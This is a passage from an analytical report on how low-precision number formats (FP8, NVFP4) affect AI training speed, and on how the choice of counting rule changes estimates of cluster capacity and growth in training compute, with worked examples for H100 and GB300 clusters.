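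Large dense models speed up the most because their big matrices keep the Tensor Cores busy. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, matrix multiplications take about 70% of the time in the dense Llama 3 405B but less than half in DeepSeek-V3, whose many small experts use the chip less efficiently. All four models in the list of disclosed runs are mixtures of experts, so the 1.2x speedups are probably a better guide to current large runs than the 1.73x speedup.

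The MaxText results also show that comparing formats across different chips can be misleading. On the 405-billion-parameter model, the GB300 was 35% faster than the GB200 in FP8, although NVIDIA gives the two chips the same FP8 peak. Comparing NVFP4 on a GB300 with FP8 on a GB200 would give a speedup of 2.3 times, much of it unrelated to the format.

These are vendor benchmarks of tuned configurations. The MaxText runs lasted 50 steps, and the Megatron Core tests forced tokens to spread evenly among the experts, which real training doesn't guarantee. NVIDIA also reports "no measurable accuracy cost" for NVFP4 in MaxText, based on an average loss gap of 0.026 over part of a longer 8-billion-parameter run. At a loss of about 3.9, that is 0.7%, similar to other FP4 results. An average gap of that size isn't negligible just because the loss varies from step to step.

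In a run of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a speedup of 1.59 over BF16 would be enough to offset a loss gap of 0.3%, but a gap of 1% would require a speedup of 2.0 to 2.7.

### Attention, communication and the cost of rounding

The work that doesn't speed up depends partly on the length of the text, because most recipes keep the attention products in BF16. The Megatron Core report puts them at 10–15% of operations for short sequences but 69% at 64,000 tokens. If running time were proportional to operations, doing the other 31% six times as fast would speed up training by only

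1 ÷ (0.69 + 0.31 ÷ 6) ≈ 1.35.

Developers who train on long documents or long chains of reasoning have less to gain from FP4, unless they also use lower precision for attention.

Memory traffic limits many of the smaller steps. Normalisation and activation functions do little arithmetic on each number they read, so faster Tensor Cores don't help them. Rounding adds more traffic because, as Wehrstedt explains, a separate rounding step has to read a BF16 tensor from memory and write the shorter version back. Developers try to avoid this by fusing rounding with the operation that produces the tensor. Hopper chips such as the H100 also need extra copies of some tensors, because their FP8 multiplication requires numbers in a particular order in memory.

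NVFP4 makes the rounding step more complicated. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, NVIDIA's software computes each random Hadamard transform twice, once to find the tensor's largest value and again to round the transformed values, because repeating the arithmetic is quicker than storing the results in BF16 and reading them back. In a mixture of experts, the software also pads each expert's batch with zeros to a multiple of 128 tokens so that the rounding and multiplication routines run efficiently.

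Communication is the other main constraint. In DeepSeek-V3, moving tokens between experts on different machines took about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek did both at once. Suppose a BF16 run takes one second to compute a step and one second to communicate, with perfect overlap. If FP8 halves the computation time and the communication time stays the same, the step still takes one second. DeepSeek reduced the traffic by sending tokens to the experts in FP8, but it kept the returned results in BF16. Together these take 3 bytes per value instead of 4, so the example step would take 0.75 seconds, a speedup of 1.33.

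Shorter formats don't always reduce the traffic between chips. MXFP8 needs one version of the weights rounded along the rows and another along the columns. Sending both takes 16 bits per weight, the same as BF16, so NVIDIA's software sends BF16 instead. With NVFP4, it sends two 4-bit versions, which halves the traffic. Thinking Machines Lab found that communication became a bottleneck once its computation was faster, and began compressing the messages.

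### What outsiders can infer about undisclosed runs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely say which formats they train in, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the format of many recent high-profile models. It found that early users of new formats tended to be developers of relatively large models, often in the top tenth by compute for their year. Some closed developers therefore probably adopted FP8 early, but the finding doesn't show which ones or for which models.

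A training run on H100s can't have used FP4 arithmetic because the chip doesn't support it, and a run on A100s can't have used FP8 arithmetic for the same reason. A run on Blackwell chips could have used 16-bit, FP8 or FP4 arithmetic.

A finished model's format is weak evidence of the format used in training. Meta compresses Llama 4 Scout to 4-bit integers so that it fits on one H100, but didn't train it in that format. Training speed is seldom conclusive either, because it proves that a run used a format shorter than BF16 only if it exceeds the chip's BF16 peak. DeepSeek-V3 and Behemoth both ran at speeds that BF16 could have reached, while NVIDIA's fastest MaxText run reached 3,633 teraFLOP/s on a GB300, or 145% of the BF16 peak.

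Analysts using the hardware method can reduce the uncertainty by working from measured speeds. The usual utilisation of 30–50% fits the BF16 runs here, which reached 30–52% of the BF16 peak. But the 8-bit runs reached only 18–42% of the FP8 peak, and the runs mainly in NVFP4 reached 15–24% of the FP4 peak.

Take the hypothetical 30-day run on 3,000 GB300s. Assuming 40% of peak in every format gave estimates from 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ in FP4. NVIDIA's measured speeds on the same chip give a narrower range:

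| Model and format | Speed per GPU (petaFLOP/s) | Operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, MXFP8 | 1.23 | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 | 2.10 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B, NVFP4 | 3.63 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |

The type of model matters about as much as the format. Both 8-bit runs use the same peak, yet their totals differ by a factor of 1.7, the same as the difference between the two Llama totals. An analyst who knows that a model is a mixture of experts but not which format its developer used should start from the measured speed of a similar model. Multiplying an FP4 peak by 40% would probably give an answer several times too high.

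## How each counting rule changes the growth that new clusters appear to deliver

An analyst who uses the wrong peak speed can misestimate the compute of a single run severalfold. In a trend, the error depends on whether the older and newer points follow the same rule. If the analyst plots the older cluster at its BF16 speed and the newer one at its FP4 speed, the apparent growth combines the change of format with the improvement in the chips, and a reader can't separate the two.

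### Replacing 100,000 H100s with 100,000 GB300s

Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 H100s and replaces them two years later with 100,000 GB300s. At NVIDIA's published dense peak speeds, the H100 cluster provides 99 exaFLOP/s in BF16 and 198 in FP8. The GB300 cluster provides 250 in BF16, 500 in FP8 and 1,500 in FP4.

| Counting rule | Ratio | Growth per year | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same format in both years | 2.5× | 1.6× | How much faster could the new chips do the same work in the same format? |
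| BF16, then FP8 | 5.1× | 2.2× | How far does the ceiling rise for a developer who also moves from BF16 to FP8? |
| FP8, then FP4 | 7.6× | 2.8× | How do the two chips compare, each in its fastest format? |
| BF16, then FP4 | 15× | 3.9× | How far does the ceiling rise for a developer who also moves from BF16 to FP4? |
| TPP, including FP4 | 3.8× | 1.9× | How much has peak capacity grown if shorter numbers count for less? |
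| Realised speed with a loss discount | about 3–4× | 1.7–2.0× | How much more useful training can the developer do in the same time? |

Only a comparison in the same number format isolates the improvement in the hardware. The GB300 can perform 2.5 times as many operations per second as the H100 in both BF16 and FP8. NVIDIA advertises a "7.5x increase", but that figure compares FP4 on the GB300 with FP8 on the H100.

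For the realised figure, start with the GB300's 2.5-fold advantage in BF16. Moving from BF16 to NVFP4 made NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter test model train 1.59 times as fast, which brings the total to 4.0. If the loss gap is 0.3%, each operation is worth about 0.7 to 0.8 of a BF16 operation in a run the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra's:

2.53 × 1.59 × (0.7 to 0.8) ≈ 2.8 to 3.2.

A developer who stops at FP8 does about as well. The speedup is only 1.22 to 1.32, but quality barely drops, so the result is 3.1 to 3.3. Large dense models gain more from FP4 and might reach 4. With a loss gap of 1%, the NVFP4 figure falls to between 1.6 and 2.0, and the developer would do better to stay in BF16.

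These estimates assume that both chips get equally close to their BF16 peaks and that the discount stays the same in larger runs. The first assumption may be too cautious. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 at 385 teraFLOP/s per H800, and NVIDIA later ran the same model 3.2 times as fast on GB300s, with 8-bit arithmetic in both cases. The chips' peaks differ by a factor of only 2.5. Faster links between chips and newer software probably explain much of the remaining speedup.

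Keeping the number of GPUs constant hides increases in each GPU's transistor count and power draw. According to NVIDIA, a GB300 has 208 billion transistors across two dies and draws up to 1,400 watts, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors and draws up to 700 watts. In a fixed format, the GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, with 2.6 times the transistors and twice the power. Its BF16 speed per watt is only 1.26 times the H100's, a gain of 12% a year. Comparing FP4 on the GB300 with BF16 on the H100 gives 7.6 times the speed per watt, so the choice of format would account for most of the apparent progress on a chart of capacity per watt.

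### A 100-day run on a one-gigawatt site

The same problem affects estimates of operations performed that are based only on the size of a data centre. For example, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis had an estimated 1.112 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts of IT power in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). At 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU, that is about 440,000 GPUs. The site uses B200s and B300s, and if all of them were the slightly slower versions for eight-GPU servers, the count would be about 490,000. The lower count implies 2.15 kilowatts per GPU, which is plausible because the servers' other processors and the network also need power.

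"One gigawatt" can mean IT power, which excludes cooling, or the total power of the facility. To get the total, Epoch AI normally multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At 1.4, a site that draws one gigawatt in total can power only about 330,000 of these GPUs. The calculation here uses 440,000, which draw roughly one gigawatt of IT power, and treats them all as GB300s.

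A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. At 35% of the BF16 peak, the total is

440,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.35 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The other estimates differ only in the speed they assume:

| Assumed speed | Speed per GPU (petaFLOP/s) | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 35% of the BF16 peak | 0.88 | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |
| BF16 speed times a measured NVFP4 speedup of 1.59 | 1.4 | 5.3 × 10²⁷ |
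| 35% of the FP8 peak | 1.75 | 6.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 15–24% of the FP4 peak, as in NVIDIA's tests | 2.3–3.6 | 0.9–1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 35% of the FP4 peak | 5.25 | 2.0 × 10²⁸ |

Applying a BF16 utilisation rate to the FP4 peak gives 2.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is six times too high if the developer trained in BF16, and 3.8 times too high if it trained in NVFP4 and got the measured 1.59× speedup. Each GPU would also have to run at 5.25 petaFLOP/s, about 45% faster than in NVIDIA's fastest MaxText test on the same chip.

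The mistake looks even worse as a growth rate. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in September 2024 was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A 100-day BF16 run on 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation comes to 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Two years later, the Colossus 2 run is 11 times as large in BF16, or 3.3× growth a year. With the NVFP4 speedup it is 18 times as large, or 4.2× a year. With 35% of the FP4 peak it is 67 times as large, or 8.2× a year, and an analyst would report a dramatic acceleration that came mainly from applying the 35% to the wrong peak.

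Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) avoids this by projecting future training runs from the speed a chip achieves. It starts from about 495 teraFLOP/s for the H100, which could mean 50% utilisation in 16-bit or 25% in 8-bit.

### A one-time rise and a lasting growth rate

A cluster's capacity is the product of three things:

number of chips × speed per chip in a fixed format × speed ratio between the new format and the fixed one.

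Companies can keep buying more chips and manufacturers can keep improving them, but the format ratio rises when developers adopt a shorter format and then stays constant. On a logarithmic chart, where steady growth is a straight line, the change of format shifts the line up without changing its later slope.

Suppose that clusters grow 2.5-fold every year in any one format, and that an analyst's series changes from BF16 to FP4 between year 2 and year 4. These are the growth rates per year that would appear:

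| Period | BF16 throughout | Change to FP4 peaks (6×) | Change with a realised gain of 1.6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–2 | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Years 2–4 | 2.5× | 6.1× | 3.2× |
| Years 4–8 | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Average over 8 years | 2.5× | 3.1× | 2.7× |

The average of 3.1× a year doesn't match the growth rate in any of the periods. Extending it for another five years would overestimate capacity in year 13 by a factor of three, even if the FP4 figures were the right measure of the new clusters. At 2.5× a year, a sixfold jump equals about two years of growth, and a 1.6-fold gain equals six months.

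Growth returns to normal with NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin. NVIDIA gives Rubin a peak of 35 petaFLOP/s for training in NVFP4, so replacing 100,000 GB300s with the same number of Rubin GPUs would multiply FP4 capacity by 2.3. An analyst who expected this replacement to repeat the 15-fold rise from the H100 in BF16 to the GB300 in FP4 would overestimate the growth by a factor of more than six.

In practice, the rise is more gradual than in the table. New formats have taken several years to spread, and developers can keep moving more of a model's operations into 4 bits after first adopting the format, so the gain may look like steady growth for some time. It is still limited, because only two halvings remain below 4 bits. Those are likely to be harder to use, since a 2-bit format has only four values.

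A forecaster can allow for possible moves to 8-bit and 4-bit training by adding a limited extra gain. In its 2025 projection, Epoch AI assumes that chip performance rises about 1.4× a year, with a range of 1.3× to 1.6× that covers both these moves and uncertainty about the trend. After five years, growth at 1.6× gives about twice the performance of growth at 1.4×. That is a reasonable allowance for the speedups developers have measured, and far below the sixfold ratio of the GB300's peaks. Over 15 years, though, the same range would allow for an extra factor of more than seven, so it isn't suitable for forecasts much longer than five years.

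### How much precision contributed to past growth

Lower-precision formats have already contributed a good deal to the historical trend. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains why the electrical power needed for frontier training grew more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI estimates improvements over ten years of 12-fold from more efficient hardware, 8-fold from lower-precision formats and 4-fold from longer training runs.

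| Source of improvement | Over ten years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency | 12× | 1.28× |
| Lower-precision formats | 8× | 1.23× |
| Longer training runs | 4× | 1.15× |
| All three | 384× | 1.81× |

Training compute grew about 4× a year in the same analysis, or roughly a millionfold in ten years. The 8-fold gain from precision accounts for about 15% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Without it, and with everything else unchanged, compute would have grown about 3.2× a year instead of 4×, and doubled every seven months instead of every six.

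The 8-fold figure is larger than the fourfold reduction in bits, from 32 to 8. It probably includes some of the speedup from Tensor Cores, so it could overestimate the gain from the next halving of bits.

Evidence on individual chips fits the split between hardware and precision gains. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that 16-bit performance rose 36% a year, and treated better number formats and Tensor Cores as additional gains. At that rate, a chip becomes about 22 times as fast in ten years. The 12-fold gain in efficiency is smaller because newer chips also use more power. Epoch AI likewise separates the two, and expects the move to lower precision to add to the normal improvement in energy efficiency.

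The useful length of a training run is also limited. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources. On the current trend, developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

If lower precision and longer runs stopped adding to growth, and the other sources continued at their ten-year averages, training compute would grow about 2.8× a year instead of 4×, and double every eight months instead of every six. Developers could make up the difference by buying more chips, but their costs would then rise faster than before. A trend line fitted to total operations does not predict this slowdown, because it extends the gains from shorter formats and longer runs as if they were as repeatable as buying more GPUs.

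### Which rules the published growth rates follow

Three widely used growth rates follow three different rules, so a move to FP8 or FP4 would affect each of them differently:

| Series | Growth per year | Counting rule | Effect of a move to FP8 | Effect of a move to FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | Peak 16-bit speed | None | None |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5× | Peak 8-bit speed | None | None, unless the unit changes |
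| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | All operations equal | A rise, if developers use the time saved for more training | A rise, if developers use the time saved for more training |

Pilz and colleagues fitted their trend to 57 supercomputers that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. They used 16-bit speed partly because a forecast based on each system's fastest format would imply that developers will keep moving to shorter formats. Using each system's highest speed among the 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit formats instead raises the growth rate for all systems only from 2.54× to 2.55× a year.

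The agreement is partly a coincidence. Ranking systems by their fastest format changes which ones make the top ten. Growth in speed per chip rises from 1.60× to 1.77× a year, but growth in the number of chips falls from 1.60× to 1.46×, and the two changes cancel. Among company-owned systems the number of chips grows at almost the same rate under both rules, so the effect of the format is visible:

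| Company-owned systems, growth per year | 16-bit | Fastest of 32-, 16- and 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Total performance | 2.69× | 3.00× |
| Number of chips | 1.82× | 1.83× |
| Performance per chip | 1.50× | 1.65× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.33× | 1.47× |
| Energy efficiency | 1.27× | 1.40× |

The total grows about 12% a year faster when 8-bit speed counts. Over the six years of data, that compounds to a factor of almost exactly two, the speed ratio between FP8 and BF16 on an H100, so a single doubling appears as a higher annual growth rate. Extending both trends for five years beyond March 2025 would widen the gap by another factor of 1.7, which assumes most of the gain from halving the number of bits again. The 90% intervals for the two totals overlap slightly, so the data alone don't prove the difference, but its size is what one would expect from the chips' specifications.

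**Chips sold.** Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin. Epoch AI counts these chips at their 8-bit speed, so the series doesn't change when developers move to FP8 or FP4.

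Changing the unit would have a large effect, because GB300s went from none of the spending to more than half of it within a year. The quarterly data behind the price-performance study of Epoch AI list spending and performance per dollar for each type of chip. Multiplying the two gives the capacity sold under different rules. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, it grew:

- about 2.3-fold if NVIDIA's newest chips count at their 8-bit speed
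- about 2.8-fold by TPP, including the GB300's extra FP4 speed
- about 3.8-fold if the GB200 and GB300 count at their FP4 speed and an FP4 operation equals an 8-bit one

This rough calculation leaves every other chip's rating unchanged. The chips sold and the money spent are the same in all three cases. Once nearly all new chips have an equally fast FP4 mode, the three growth rates should converge again, so 3.8 would be a bad basis for a forecast.

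Peak speed is an incomplete measure of capacity in any number format. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. An analyst who studies the use of finished models and counts only peak operations would therefore miss much of the growth, even with a perfect rule for counting operations at different precisions.

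**Training compute.** Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000× in total. For notable models more broadly, it has grown 4.4× a year since 2010. Both series count every operation equally, whatever its format, so a change of format has no effect by itself. If a developer switches from BF16 to NVFP4, trains 1.59 times as fast and uses all the time saved for more training, the model's total rises by a factor of 1.59. At 5× a year, that equals about three and a half months of growth. The increase would be hard to notice because the estimates may be wrong by a factor of three.

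A sixfold error from multiplying an FP4 peak by a BF16 utilisation would be much easier to see. If it affected only the newest models in the series, growth between 2020 and 2026 would appear as about 6.7× a year instead of 5×.

Pilz and colleagues compared the speed that the largest training runs needed with the capacity of company-owned supercomputers. They estimated the required speed by dividing each run's operations by its duration and an assumed utilisation of 40%. They measured capacity in each machine's fastest number format, because Epoch AI's training compute totals count operations regardless of precision. The required speed grew 3.4× a year and capacity grew 3.0×, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The largest supercomputers consistently had about ten times the capacity that the largest runs needed.

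That margin depends on the format. If developers trained in BF16 on clusters recorded at their FP8 speed, the margin was about five instead of ten. Recording GB300 clusters at their FP4 speed would inflate the margin much further. A BF16 run that used a whole GB300 cluster at 40% utilisation would appear to need only a sixth of the cluster.
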